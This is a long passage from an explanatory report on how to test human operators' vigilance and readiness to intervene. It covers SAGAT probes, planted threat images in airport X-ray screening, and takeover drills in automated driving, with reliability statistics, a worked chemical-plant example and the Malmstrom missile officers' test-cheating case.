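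The researchers measured performance in two ways. An expert watched the instructors and noted how many of 27 aspects of their work were less than satisfactory. At the end of a simulation, the expert counted the control actions still needed to move every aircraft through the airspace. A low count indicated efficient work. The two measures hardly agreed. Their correlation ranged from −0.47 to 0.14 in the four simulations that had both, so a probe that predicted one could easily fail to predict the other.

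The SAGAT answers, together with the instructors' own ratings of effort, accounted for 74 percent of the variation in remaining actions. They accounted for only 14 percent of the variation in the expert's ratings. Live probes accounted for more of the variation in the expert's ratings (53 percent, together with a workload rating) but less of the variation in remaining actions (13 percent).

Whether higher scores went with better performance also depended on the type of question. Four instructors did well on SAGAT questions about the present but poorly on those about the future, and they left an average of 24 actions undone. Two showed the opposite pattern and left only 8. Combining all six answers into one score would have hidden this difference, because right answers of one kind would have offset wrong answers of the other.

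The higher percentages are probably exaggerated because the study had only 12 participants. The researchers used a statistical procedure to select the best predictors from a list, with a lenient threshold for including them. In a small group, this procedure tends to select predictors that fit the data by chance.

The researchers also ran a harder test, in which the probe scores and the performance came from different simulations. Each instructor had earlier worked through two simulations, one alone and one with a partner. Each simulation contained five planted errors, such as a pilot who misread an instruction back, and the researchers scored four of them. Neither kind of probe predicted how many of the scored errors the instructors caught alone, but SAGAT answers about the present accounted for 20 percent of the variation in how many they caught with a partner.

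The probe scores may have predicted performance poorly partly because the error counts were too unstable for any probe to predict well. Instructors who caught many errors alone did not tend to catch more than others with a partner (r = −0.18). Only four errors counted in each simulation, so one lucky catch changed the score by 25 percentage points.

Another research team trained 21 people who had no air traffic control experience to use a simple simulator. Participants answered six live questions while they worked in one 20-minute session, and 15 SAGAT-style questions when the traffic had stopped in another.

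How quickly participants answered live questions predicted safety better than how many SAGAT questions they answered correctly. Answer time accounted for 37 percent of the variation in airspace violations, such as letting two aircraft come too close, while SAGAT scores accounted for 12 percent. This difference was statistically significant only when the researchers also took workload into account. Participants who answered more slowly also had more collisions and fewer aircraft leaving the airspace correctly. Neither method predicted how long aircraft were delayed.

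However, slow answers did not go with more violations among participants who reported a high workload. The researchers suspected that these participants had neglected the questions to keep up with the traffic, so their answer times reflected workload as well as awareness. The same is likely to be true of operators dealing with a failure.

The live questions also worsened participants' performance. In the average session with live questions, new aircraft waited a total of 3,545 seconds for participants to accept them, compared with 2,491 seconds in the session with questions at the end. About two fewer aircraft left the airspace correctly when the questions were live. The session with questions at the end had no interruptions, so the comparison shows how much live questions hurt performance, but not whether pausing to ask them would have hurt it less.

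Most of these comparisons also used probe scores and performance from the same session, so a participant who was tired or confused that day would do badly on both. They therefore don't test whether a score predicts performance in later sessions, which matters because a certificate has to hold for months, during shifts the examiner will never see.

### Comparing designs and certifying people

Despite this dispute, *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), by Moens et al., recommends SAGAT as current best practice, though it notes that pausing the task is impractical in much real work. The paper brings together 14 earlier reviews, which covered at least 477 studies and 38 ways of measuring awareness.

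Moens et al. acknowledge that the evidence for SAGAT's validity comes from Endsley's own reviews and that her method has been criticized. They are somewhat reassured that many different researchers carried out the original studies. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a review method that excludes weak results will exclude them no matter who obtained them.

The recommendation to use SAGAT may still be right, because the alternatives have even less support. Self-ratings mostly reflect confidence and workload, eye tracking mainly measures what people look at, and researchers have barely tested many of the other tools. An examiner who needs to measure awareness in a simulator has good reason to choose SAGAT, but it may not be accurate enough for every purpose, even if it is the best of the 38 tools.

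A newer meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (Yuan et al., 2026), also found only a moderate relation between awareness and performance. It combined 265 results on performance and on factors that might affect awareness, drawn from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024. Of those factors, the type of task was most strongly associated with awareness, so a pass mark that works for one kind of task may be too strict or too lenient for another.

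SAGAT's best results come from comparing designs or training methods, where researchers average the scores of many people. Suppose an operator has a 70 percent chance of answering each of a probe's 12 questions correctly. Luck alone will typically move her score by about 13 percentage points in either direction, but the typical error in the average score of 24 such operators is less than 3 points. A ten-point gap between two displays, each tested on 24 people, is therefore probably real, while the same gap between two operators could easily be luck.

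With a pass mark, some operators will pass or fail by luck. If the examiner requires 8 correct answers out of 12, an operator with a 70 percent chance of answering each question correctly will fail 28 percent of the time, and one with a 50 percent chance will pass 19 percent of the time. More questions would reduce these errors, but the probe still wouldn't measure skill, authority or willingness to act.

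An employer could test how well a probe works at its own plant by comparing operators' scores with their results in later drills. To have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.26, it would need more than a hundred operators. With 24, an observed correlation of 0.26 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.16 to 0.60, which is no more precise than the range from the published studies.

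A single operator's answers can still guide her training. If she misjudges the cooling system in all three of her simulated shifts, she needs training on it, even if she gets everything else right. The examiner still has to see what she does when the pump fails, even if she answers every question about the cooling system correctly.

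## Planting test cases in routine work

A planted test case is an artificial threat or error placed in an operator's ordinary work without notice, and her score depends on whether she catches it. A probe question, by contrast, alerts her that there is something to think about. Planted defects can test reviewers of AI-written code in the same way, but the best evidence comes from airports, which have planted images of weapons in baggage scans for more than twenty years.

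### How a weapon gets into a passenger's bag

An airport screener looks at X-ray images of bags and decides, often within seconds, whether each might contain a prohibited item. Real bombs almost never appear, so her ordinary work provides little evidence of how well she would spot one. Threat image projection software provides that evidence by picking a bag at random and merging a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the picture of the bag at a random position.

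If the screener suspects a threat, she presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether it was a planted image. If it was, she inspects the same bag again with the image removed. If it wasn't, staff search the bag or test it for traces of explosives. A message also appears when she misses a planted image.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (European Commission, 2015) forbids any hint that a planted image is coming. Each screener must log in with a unique identifier, and the system must be able to store individual results for at least 12 months.

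Some systems show screeners a stored picture of a whole bag with a weapon already inside. Someone can check each picture beforehand, but the method works only where screeners cannot see the real bags, as with hold luggage.

Airports usually plant threat images in the X-rays of 1 to 4 percent of bags, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023). If an EU airport uses these images for its regular image-recognition training, the library they come from must hold at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different threat articles. In the UK, the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* lists the library approved for screening equipment, so employers cannot simply fill one with easy images.

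### What happens to those who score low

EU rules require an evaluation of every screener every six months, which the employer must use to adapt training to that person's weaknesses. At many airports, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take remedial training and pass an image test before returning to the X-ray machine.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs most airport screening in the United States, checks screeners' scores monthly. Those who miss the target must attend remedial training, according to Grover's Senate testimony, *Aviation Security* (2016). The target is secret. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, so it matters whether a low score reflects the screener's performance or chance.

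### How many test cases a score needs

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 planted images that 728 screeners inspected at one European airport over four years. To measure reliability, they sorted each screener's images by time, paired neighbouring ones, and randomly split each pair between two groups. This gave every screener two hit rates from the same period. If the images measure something stable, screeners who do well on one group should also do well on the other. The correlation between the two hit rates shows how far this is true. The researchers repeated the random split 10,000 times and averaged the results.

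About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which textbooks on testing treat as the minimum for a first indication or for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a result has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining.

The Spearman–Brown formula shows how reliability changes with the length of a test:

new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

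Here r is the reliability of the original test and k is the new length divided by the original length. If a test with 100 images has a reliability of 0.7, a test with 50 images has k = 0.5 and a predicted reliability of 0.35 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.54. A test with 200 images has k = 2 and a predicted reliability of 1.4 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.82.

| Planted images per person | k | Predicted reliability |
|---|---|---|
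| 6 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.82 |
| 400 | 4 | 0.90 |

The formula assumes that every image measures the same ability, which was doubtful here because the images varied so much in difficulty. Buser and colleagues therefore compared the formula's predictions with the reliabilities they had observed for 5 to 50 images, and the two matched closely.

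The number of images needed also depends on how hard they are. In the first half-year, 93 images were enough for a reliability of 0.7, but in the eighth it took 189. By then the average hit rate had passed 90 percent, and most screeners were so near the top of the scale that their scores hardly differed. More than half of the screeners did not see 189 images in that half-year, and nobody saw the 728 needed for a reliability of 0.9.

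### An operator who sees one test a month

Suppose the chemical plant gives each operator one false reading a month. After six months, an operator has faced six, and the reliability of her score is about 0.12. After a year it is 0.22. It would take more than eight years for her to face 100 false readings. These figures assume that a planted reading is as informative as a planted X-ray image and that the operators differ as much as the screeners did, but no plausible adjustment to these assumptions would make six tests enough.

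Luck has a large effect on such a short record. An operator who catches 60 percent of faults in the long run has a 23 percent chance of catching at least five out of six. One who catches 90 percent has an 11 percent chance of missing two or more. An employer who retrained everyone with two or more misses would retrain some of the best operators and leave some of the worst alone.

Monthly tests are still useful for judging the whole workforce. With 50 operators, they produce 600 results a year, enough to estimate the overall hit rate to within about three percentage points. A single miss can also be worth investigating, because the operator may be able to say which display she was watching and why.

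Raising the rate of test cases is harder at a plant than at an airport. To reach 100 tests in half a year, the employer would have to insert about four a week. An airport screener inspects thousands of bags in that time, so the test images remain a small share of what she sees. A plant may have fewer than 20 real faults a year alongside 200 test faults, so operators would soon learn that any strange reading was probably a test. An employer who wants a reliable score for one person should run most of the cases in a simulator.

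Planted test cases also have to be safe. Under the EU rules, projected images must not impair the X-ray equipment. At the plant, the false reading should disappear as soon as the operator reports it and before she adjusts anything, because adjusting the controls in response to it could cause a real fault. Staged failures that require her to work the controls need a different set-up.

### Checking the scores against real objects

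The airport in the four-year study also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Buser and colleagues compared the results of 1,184 covert tests at the X-ray machines with the screeners' hit rates on planted images. Their analysis accounted for the type of object, the checkpoint, the machine and the difficulty of the test.

Screeners with higher hit rates on planted images were also more likely to catch real objects. The odds of catching a real object rose by 46 percent for each standard deviation in hit rate. (The paper's text gives 48 percent, but 46 matches its detailed results.) On average, screeners caught 79 percent of the real objects. At that average, a screener with a hit rate one standard deviation above the mean would catch about 85 percent, and one with a hit rate one standard deviation below it would catch about 72 percent.

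The effect is therefore real but modest. By a common conversion, it equals a correlation of about 0.2, close to the average of 0.26 for situation-awareness measures. However, each covert test gives only a single pass or fail, so no score could predict the result well. Test difficulty mattered far more. The odds of catching an object were 88 percent lower in the hardest tests than in the easiest.

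The scores in this analysis were based on an average of more than 1,000 planted images per screener, so scores based on 100 would probably predict less well. They also included images from the half-years before and after each covert test, so the result shows that the two kinds of performance are correlated, which is slightly weaker than showing that past scores predict later detections. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another.

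Screeners also caught a larger share of planted images than of real objects. A score of 90 percent on planted images can help rank a screener among her colleagues, but it does not mean she would catch 90 percent of real weapons.

### When the tested organisation runs the tests

Covert tests depend on somebody keeping them secret. TSA used local staff to organise covert tests at its airports. In the 2015 fiscal year, it hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports, and the screeners did worse than they had in the local tests. Officials told the Government Accountability Office that the contractor's first results seemed to confirm their suspicion that the local tests had not stayed covert.

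TSA then extended the contractor's work by six months, and partial results from that period suggested the gap had narrowed. It also planned to have headquarters teams take over these checks permanently, with local staff still running most of the tests. An examiner who receives an employer's covert test results should ask who knew about each test beforehand and have outsiders repeat some of the tests.

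It is also worth checking that the tests take place. Nearly 14 percent of American airports reported no results from planted images for the whole 2013 fiscal year, a gap that an average of the other airports' results would not have revealed. Officials said that software problems had kept image projection off for long periods on some new X-ray machines, and that staff at some airports with older machines had not submitted the data by hand.

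### Why the hit rate can mislead

Hofer and Schwaninger point out in *Reliable and Valid Measures of Threat Detection Performance in X-ray Screening* that an anxious screener can get a high hit rate by flagging most bags, so the false-alarm rate matters here too.

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones from the readiness to raise an alarm. It assumes that each bag gives the screener an impression of how suspicious it is. Harmless bags vary around a low average and dangerous ones around a higher average, and she flags any bag whose impression exceeds her personal threshold. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

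d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50 percent, positive above that and negative below. Someone who flags 90 percent of bags at random has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate that are both 90 percent, so their d′ is zero.

Suppose one screener flags 95 percent of dangerous bags and 30 percent of harmless ones, so her d′ is 1.64 − (−0.52), or about 2.2. A second flags 80 percent of dangerous bags and 5 percent of harmless ones, so his d′ is 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5. The second screener discriminates better despite his lower hit rate. The model predicts that if he lowered his threshold until he also flagged 30 percent of harmless bags, he would catch more than 97 percent of the dangerous ones.

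An employer might still prefer the first screener as she works now because she misses fewer weapons, even though she orders 300 needless searches per 1,000 harmless bags, compared with her colleague's 50. She may need practice in telling bags with weapons from harmless ones, while the second screener may need encouragement to flag more bags.

The calculation of d′ assumes that impressions of harmless and dangerous bags follow bell curves of equal width. When Hofer and Schwaninger analysed judgements about bombs by 62 participants, the data did not fit this model. Buser recommends a measure called dₐ, which allows dangerous bags to vary more than harmless ones:

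dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × (z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate))

Here s is the width of the curve for harmless bags divided by the width for dangerous ones. Several X-ray studies support a value of about 0.6. With that value, the first screener scores 2.4 and the second 2.2, so the order reverses. When two people have such different thresholds, the ranking depends on the model, so an examiner should report both rates alongside any combined score.

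Measuring false alarms in routine work is difficult too. A screener who rejects a bag with no planted image may have correctly spotted an oversized bottle of liquid. The airport's system counted such rejections without giving the reasons, so Buser and colleagues could not calculate a false-alarm rate. Systems that use complete stored pictures can include pictures of bags known to be harmless. The chemical plant could likewise insert harmless fluctuations alongside the false faults and count how many of the fluctuations the operator reports.

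### Test images that look artificial

A screener can also score well by learning what a planted image looks like. Software may place a bomb so that it seems to pass through the heel of a shoe, or at an angle when everything else in the tray lies straight. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images from their airport. They judged that 24 percent had at least one of these flaws, and that 26 percent showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. About a third had one or both problems. That share was 65 percent for weapons placed among loose items in a tray and 8 percent for weapons placed in a bag.

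*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) measured how much this helped by showing the same 600 pictures, with and without the weapons, to 83 other screeners. Weapons at an odd angle were easier to detect, by an estimated 6.5 percentage points, but weapons that passed through other objects were not. This is probably because an odd angle draws attention at once, whereas a screener has to see a bomb before she can notice that it passes through a shoe.

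Only about one image in six had a misaligned weapon, so the overall effect was small. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8 percent without this flaw, instead of 11.7 percent. These figures come from a statistical model of existing images, so they depend on the model's assumptions about cause and effect.

Easy bags distorted the scores much more. When the researchers left out images of bags with little in them, the hit rate fell by about ten percentage points. A real attacker would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so the usual score overstates the chance of catching one.

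Planting more of the weapons in bags of at least medium complexity would remedy both problems. Only 6 percent of the images of such bags had flaws, compared with 24 percent overall. Some weapons should still go into simple bags and trays, or screeners might learn to relax when checking them.

At the chemical plant, the equivalent flaw would be a valve reading that changes instantly or contradicts the flow meter next to it. Before using a set of planted readings, the examiner could mix them with recordings of real faults and ask experienced operators to pick out the fakes and explain their choices. If the operators do better than chance, their explanations will show what to fix.

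### Libraries that people memorise

The airport in the four-year study had two libraries, one for each type of X-ray machine. Each held about 1,000 images, showing some 250 objects from four angles. A screener saw an average of 345 planted images every half-year, about half of them from each library. At that rate, she would have seen each object in a library five or six times over four years if the airport had never replaced any images. It replaced at least 10 percent of them a year, so she still had plenty of time to learn to recognize the rest.

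Hit rates rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become better at finding weapons or had learned to recognize the test images. These explanations have opposite implications for security. Scores from the same image library can't distinguish them, but testing with new images could, because real skill should carry over to objects the screeners have never seen.

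Buser and colleagues advise airports to watch the average hit rate and, as it approaches 90 percent, to replace more images, starting with the easiest. This also restores some of the reliability lost when everyone scores near the top. For complete stored pictures, the EU rules require a library large enough that a screener should not see the same picture twice within 12 months. When only the object is stored, placing it randomly in different bags gives some protection against recognition because it reappears in new surroundings.

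A plant would have trouble producing 250 convincing faults. It can vary a fault's speed, starting point and affected equipment, but an operator who has seen a cooling pump fail five times will recognise the sixth failure. Operators can also tell each other about a planted fault at the end of a shift, so a case that everyone receives in the same week is a fair test only for those who see it first.

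### When the tests themselves raise attention

People are more likely to miss targets when they are rare, mainly because they become less willing to report one. Airports plant threat images partly to counteract this effect. Feedback on the planted images may also keep screeners motivated, since they would otherwise almost never learn whether they could catch a bomb.

This is good for security but complicates the measurement. The score shows how a screener performs when she expects a weapon every 30 bags or so, not how she would perform if the airport turned projection off. An employer who plants faults only in the weeks before an inspection will measure operators at their most alert, and the result will not hold for the rest of the year. Keeping the rate steady all year solves this by testing operators under their normal working conditions.

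Planted images may help explain some of the findings in Buser's dissertation. In a laboratory, screeners maintained their performance for a full hour, with or without breaks, although EU rules limit continuous screening to 20 minutes. In a four-month field study, their hit rate on planted images fell over time only when they had to inspect many bags per minute. Vigilance research would suggest an earlier decline. The planted images may have kept the screeners alert, but inspecting one bag after another is also much more active than watching a steady display, so the results don't show that the plant operator could watch her screens for an hour without a decline.

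Feedback can also mislead screeners. A screener who presses the button and sees that there was no planted image may conclude that the bag is safe, even though a real weapon would produce the same message. Covert tests help correct this because the test object is still in the bag after the message appears.

Automated detection will make planted images harder to design. A European Civil Aviation Conference task force is preparing a paper on using planted images with software that detects prohibited items (ECAC, 2026). If the software marks a planted gun with a red box, a screener can catch it by looking at the box. Some planted images must therefore show weapons that the software fails to mark, to test whether the screener is still searching for herself.

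## Drills in which the operator must take control

An intervention drill is a staged failure that the operator has to correct. A planted test case ends when she reports it, but in a drill she also has to choose a response and carry it out before a deadline. A drill can therefore show whether she is willing and authorised to act, and whether she can do so in time. Gaze records and correct answers cannot show this. The main weaknesses of drills are that an operator may face only a few a year and often knows when one is coming.

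### Choosing the failure and the deadline

The examiner should pick a failure that the operator can fix and the automation cannot. The failure should come with only the warnings the operator would get at work, because a warning makes the task much easier. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates alerts with takeover times about 65 percent shorter.

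*The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) describes a test-track experiment in which the car signalled drivers to take over shortly before an obstacle came into view, and none of them hit it. In the Volvo experiments without a warning, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle. The experiments also differed in other ways, but adding an alarm to a drill probably makes it easier than a real failure that would give no warning.

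The examiner should set the operator's deadline by taking the moment at which the failure would cause harm and subtracting the time the remedy needs to take effect and a safety margin. The deadline should not be based on the time most operators achieve, because their speed doesn't affect how fast a reactor overheats. If practised operators who know about the failure in advance still miss the deadline, the plant needs an earlier alarm or an automatic pump.

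### A cooling failure in seconds

Suppose the chemical plant's simulator runs the pump failure again. The clock starts when the cooling valve passes 85 percent open, the first clear sign of trouble. The valve is fully open after 240 seconds, and the reactor reaches a damaging temperature after 540. The standby pump has to run at full flow for 60 seconds before the temperature stops rising, and the examiner keeps another 60 seconds as a margin. To pass, the operator must therefore have the standby pump at full flow within 540 − 60 − 60 = 420 seconds.

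A practised operator needs 180 seconds to start the pump, which leaves 240 seconds before that. The examiner allots 90 of these to noticing, 90 to understanding and 60 to deciding. The table compares this plan with one operator's drill.

| Stage | What marks its end | Time allowed | Time she took | Deadline | Her clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | She opens the valve display | 90 s | 150 s | 90 s | 150 s |
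| Understanding | She tells a colleague that the pump is failing | 90 s | 45 s | 180 s | 195 s |
| Deciding | She begins the starting procedure | 60 s | 15 s | 240 s | 210 s |
| Acting | The standby pump reaches full flow | 180 s | 220 s | 420 s | 430 s |

The operator fails the drill by ten seconds. She acted with 50 seconds left to save the reactor, but the examiner had set the time limit a minute early to allow for difficulties that the drill leaves out, such as a second alarm or the shock of a real emergency.

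Only the final deadline should decide the result, because an operator who notices the fault late may make up the time by understanding it quickly. The other deadlines show which steps were slow. This operator was 30 seconds ahead when she began the pump-start procedure but lost 40 seconds carrying it out, so she needs to practice it. The examiner should also ask why she took 150 seconds to notice the fault, since she would not be able to catch up if a fault developed faster.

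An observer can't see exactly when an operator finishes understanding or deciding, so the examiner should write down in advance what will count as the end of each and have two people score the recording separately. If site rules require the shift manager's approval, the drill should include the phone call, and whoever plays the manager should take as long to answer as the real one does.

### Scoring the action as well as the time

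An operator can respond quickly but badly. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) summarises a meta-analysis of 129 studies of takeover time, but notes that the meta-analysis did not examine takeover quality.

A score based only on time doesn't show whether a driver checked the next lane before swerving. In the Volvo experiments, only six of the 55 drivers who avoided the obstacle braked, and the rest only steered. That worked on an empty track, but on a busy road a driver who swerves without checking may hit another car.

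At the plant, the examiner can record the highest temperature the reactor reaches and list in advance the errors that mean an automatic fail. One such error might be stopping the weak pump before the standby pump is running, which would leave the reactor with no cooling. An operator who made this error and finished in 390 seconds would have performed worse than one who took 415 seconds and kept the reactor cool throughout.

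Some sessions should contain only a harmless disturbance. Otherwise, an operator who shuts the plant down at the first odd reading could pass every drill.

### A surprise for 96 drivers

People's expectations of a machine may affect how they respond when it fails. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) tested this for NHTSA with 96 drivers aged 24 to 54 in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*. They modified an Infiniti to have two versions of automatic steering. The good version kept the car centred and handled most curves, while the poor one let the car wander from side to side and needed help on curves.

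Before driving, each participant watched a presentation that described either a capable system, which might need help in rare circumstances, or a limited one, which would probably need help. For half of the participants, the description did not match the car.

Participants drove on public roads for about 45 minutes and then made 12 runs on a test track at 40 mph. On some runs they sent text messages or watched a video on a phone. The seventh run included a surprise event, with no alarm. For half of the drivers, the car veered across the right-hand lane marking. For the other half, the car ahead swerved aside and revealed another that had braked sharply from 40 to 20 mph.

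Neither the description nor the quality of the steering significantly affected how long the event lasted. Thirteen drivers (14 percent) had not reacted after six seconds, when the experimenter intervened. The description did affect what drivers were doing just before the event, when those told the system was capable had about three times the odds of having their hands off the wheel most of the time (plausible range 1.0 to 9.4).

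The lack of a significant difference in response times is weak evidence that training doesn't matter. Each combination of description and steering had only 24 drivers, split between two surprises, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

The slow car ahead was also a poor choice of failure. The Infiniti's cruise control could slow down for it without help, and several drivers who were looking ahead let it do so, saying afterwards that they wanted to "see what the car would do". Russell and colleagues counted the event as over once the cruise control had matched the other car's speed, so the drill could not separate drivers who had correctly judged that the car would cope from those who would have waited too long if it hadn't. An examiner can avoid this by choosing a failure that gets worse until someone acts.

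### Did holding the wheel speed up the response?

In the Volvo experiments, drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed about as often as those who didn't. Pipkorn and colleagues used video to time each step of the drivers' responses. This table gives median times before the car reached the obstacle, for the 60 drivers in the experiment with equal groups.

| | Hands required on the wheel (30 drivers) | No such requirement (30 drivers) |
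|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.5 seconds before | 7.6 seconds before |
| Start of steering | 1.3 seconds before | 1.6 seconds before |

Neither difference was statistically significant, and the drivers with their hands on the wheel steered slightly later. Moving the hands to the wheel takes little time, so requiring drivers to keep them there could shorten the response only slightly.

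Both groups started steering about six seconds after looking surprised. The car in front hid the obstacle for much of that time, so they had some reason to wait. Noticing the problem earlier did not lead to earlier steering. Drivers who faced the inflatable car looked surprised two seconds sooner than those who faced the garbage bag, but the two groups started steering at about the same time.

Drivers' trust in the car was more closely linked to when they steered, though they rated that trust only afterwards. Drivers who had trusted the car to handle the obstacle steered 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for those who had not. At 70 km/h, the difference is about 16 metres.

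These results may not apply to other failures. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that if a car suddenly steered the wrong way, a driver holding the wheel might correct it by reflex. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* cites a recent study in which drivers reacted faster to silent failures of the automation with their hands on the wheel than with their hands off. To test whether a posture rule helps, an examiner should therefore stage several kinds of failure.

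### Takeovers in real traffic

Researchers can ask a driver to take over among other road users, where they can't stage a near-crash. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022) did this with 30 Volvo employees on a main road in Gothenburg. Someone in the back seat drove the car so that it appeared to drive itself. Participants did not have to supervise the car and could read or use their phones. Four times, a tone and a message on the instrument panel gave them six seconds to take over by holding down two buttons on the steering wheel.

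The request to take control drew drivers' eyes away from the road. When it came, 37 percent of their glances were on the road ahead, but one second later only 8 percent were, mostly because drivers had looked down to read the message. They took about 15 seconds, or about 330 metres at 80 km/h, to return to the level of attention they showed in manual driving.

Timing the takeover only until the driver pressed the buttons would therefore have counted it as successful before the driver had looked at the traffic properly. At the plant, the clock should run until the operator has the temperature under control, not just until she switches the pump to manual. The examiner should also check which displays she consulted before she touched any controls. She may do better than these drivers, who did not have to watch the road, because watching the plant is her job.

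### Simulator, test track or live system

The setting limits which failures an examiner can stage.

| Setting | What it can stage | Why results may not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Any failure the software can model, including one that ends in disaster | Nobody can get hurt, and the model may be simpler than the real system |
| Test track, or equipment out of service | Real controls and a limited danger, such as an inflatable car | The surroundings are empty, and the operator may suspect that something will happen |
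| Live system with a safety backstop | Planned handovers amid real work | Dangerous failures are out of the question, and the operator may rely on the backstop |

There is some evidence that operators respond about as quickly in simple simulators as in elaborate ones. In a meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang et al. (2019) found almost no correlation (−0.04) between a simulator's realism and the average takeover time. But only five of the studies used a real car, so the result mostly compares simulators with one another.

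Track results may also differ from simulator results for reasons unrelated to the setting. In the experiment with a takeover request, drivers responded about as well after automated driving as after manual driving, whereas earlier simulator studies found that automation made responses worse. Pipkorn thinks the timing of the request explains this difference better than the track does. None of these comparisons links people's results in a drill to what they later did in a real emergency.

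An operator who knows there is a safety backup may relax. In the public-road study, participants could see the head and shoulders of the person in the back seat, whom the researchers had described as a safety measure. Pipkorn and colleagues suspect that this encouraged long looks away from the road, one of which lasted about five minutes. In the NHTSA study, a cover hid the rear steering wheel, and participants learned what it was for only after the surprise. The researchers then asked participants whether they still wanted to take part, and all did.

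The full pump failure should be run in the simulator. On the live plant, the operator could take manual control of a healthy cooling system, with a second operator and the automatic shutdown as backup. The live drill would show whether the real controls and phone lines work as they do in the simulator, but not whether she would notice a fault.

### Why a second drill is easier than the first

In Zhang et al.'s meta-analysis, people who were asked to take over twice were on average a second faster the second time. This is a large gain, since the average takeover took 2.7 seconds. People who could anticipate a request were about half a second faster than those who couldn't, although this figure comes from five or fewer studies.

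A drill can also change how people behave afterwards. In the NHTSA study, drivers kept their hands on the wheel more after the surprise, and while watching videos they spent 8 percentage points less of their time looking away from the road. They did this even though the researchers had told them that no more surprises were planned. This is good for safety, but it means that the next drill would test a more cautious driver.

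The public-road study found no significant change in drivers' attention over the four requests. However, the participants had practised taking over several times before the first request, so the study could not measure their response to a completely new situation.

According to Landman (2018), regulations require standard scenarios in pilots' initial and recurrent checks, which makes the checks fairly predictable. Landman compared predictable training with unpredictable and varied simulator sessions, and found that the varied sessions prepared pilots better for an unexpected situation. The two groups did not differ significantly in the control tests, so those tests alone would have missed the benefit.

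A surprised operator has to work out what is happening as well as respond to it. Landman told PsyPost (2018) that skills learned only from scripted scenarios "may not hold up in an emergency", but that it is still unclear how best to train pilots for surprises.

An announced drill is still worth running, because an operator who can't start the standby pump when she knows what is coming almost certainly can't do it at 4 a.m. without warning. Passing shows that she has the skill, but little about whether she would notice the fault. Testing that requires a drill whose date and type of failure the operator can't predict. Each failure is new to her only once, so the examiner needs several of similar difficulty and, as with planted faults, should not give everyone the same one at once.

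### How missile officers passed their tests

Repeated tests that affect careers give people a reason to cheat. A Defense Department (2014) briefing reported the results of an official investigation into nuclear missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Each month, the officers took three written tests of about 30 questions and completed a simulator session. The pass mark was 90 percent, but commanders pressed for 100, and in some cases promotions depended on test scores alone.

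Four officers were at the centre of a group that shared test answers by text message and photograph. Garamone's *34 ICBM launch officers implicated in cheating probe* gives the first official count of 34 officers. The investigation eventually reviewed 88 cases and confirmed misconduct in 79. According to Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired*, 71 of those officers had sent or received test material, three had asked for it without success, and five had known about the cheating and kept quiet.

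The commanders had not noticed the cheating. Investigators found the answers by chance on phones they examined in a drug case, and found signs that the cheating went back two years. Average scores would not have revealed it either. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force retested about 500 missile crew members within 48 hours of learning of it, and their average of 95.5 percent was in line with earlier results. Most of those 500 were not under suspicion, but this average is consistent with the Air Force's view that the officers who cheated could have passed honestly but wanted perfect scores.

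The investigation report, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*, also blamed leaders who demanded high scores while quietly tolerating help for weaker colleagues. The Air Force found no evidence of cheating at its other missile bases, but when reporters asked how thoroughly it had looked, officials mainly described questioning the crews.

These were written tests, but drills can have the same problem. A message such as "it's the cooling pump today" could invalidate a month of drills. Outsiders should therefore choose the failure and the time, as in covert tests at airports.

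The Air Force responded by recording only a pass or a fail and giving more weight to performance on duty. It planned to adopt the system it already used for aircrews, whose evaluation every 17 months combines written tests, a simulated emergency and observation of a real mission. Because missile crews can't launch a missile as a test, evaluators would observe their everyday decisions and test their handling of emergencies in the simulator.

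Reporting only a pass or fail removes the reward for a perfect score, but it also hides by what margin someone passed. An examiner can avoid hiding the margin by giving the exact times to the operator and her trainer and only the result to her employer. Some simulator sessions should not count towards an evaluation. At Malmstrom, even the monthly practice sessions had turned into evaluations, which left officers little chance to make mistakes and learn from them.

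### How many clean drills are enough

An operator who passes ten drills in a row may still be unreliable. If her true failure rate is p, the chance that she passes n drills in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, the examiner looks for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

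For ten drills, this gives 1 − 0.74, or about 26 percent.

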